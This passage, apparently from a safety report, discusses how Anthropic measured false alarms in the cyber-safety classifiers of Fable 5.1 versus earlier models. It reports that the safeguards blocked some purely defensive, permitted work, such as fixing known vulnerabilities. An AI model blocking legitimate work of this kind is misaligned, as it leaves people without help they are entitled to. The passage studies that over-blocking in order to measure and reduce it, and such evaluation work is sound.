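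Requests from this source are useful for testing false alarms, since legitimate requests that look suspicious are the most likely to trigger them, but they are poor for measuring recall. Fable 5.1's safeguard also begins with a probe, which may miss the same requests that are missing from this source.

Part of the improvement also comes from a change of policy, because Anthropic began letting everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code with Fable 5.1. Blocking such a request was correct in June but counted as a false alarm in September. To find out whether the classifier itself has become more accurate, a tester would have to grade both versions by the same rules.

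To test the safeguards on ordinary defensive work, such as fixing known vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Using other models' traffic helps because Fable 5's own traffic may contain too few of the requests its classifiers handled worst, if people it kept blocking stopped bringing it this kind of work.
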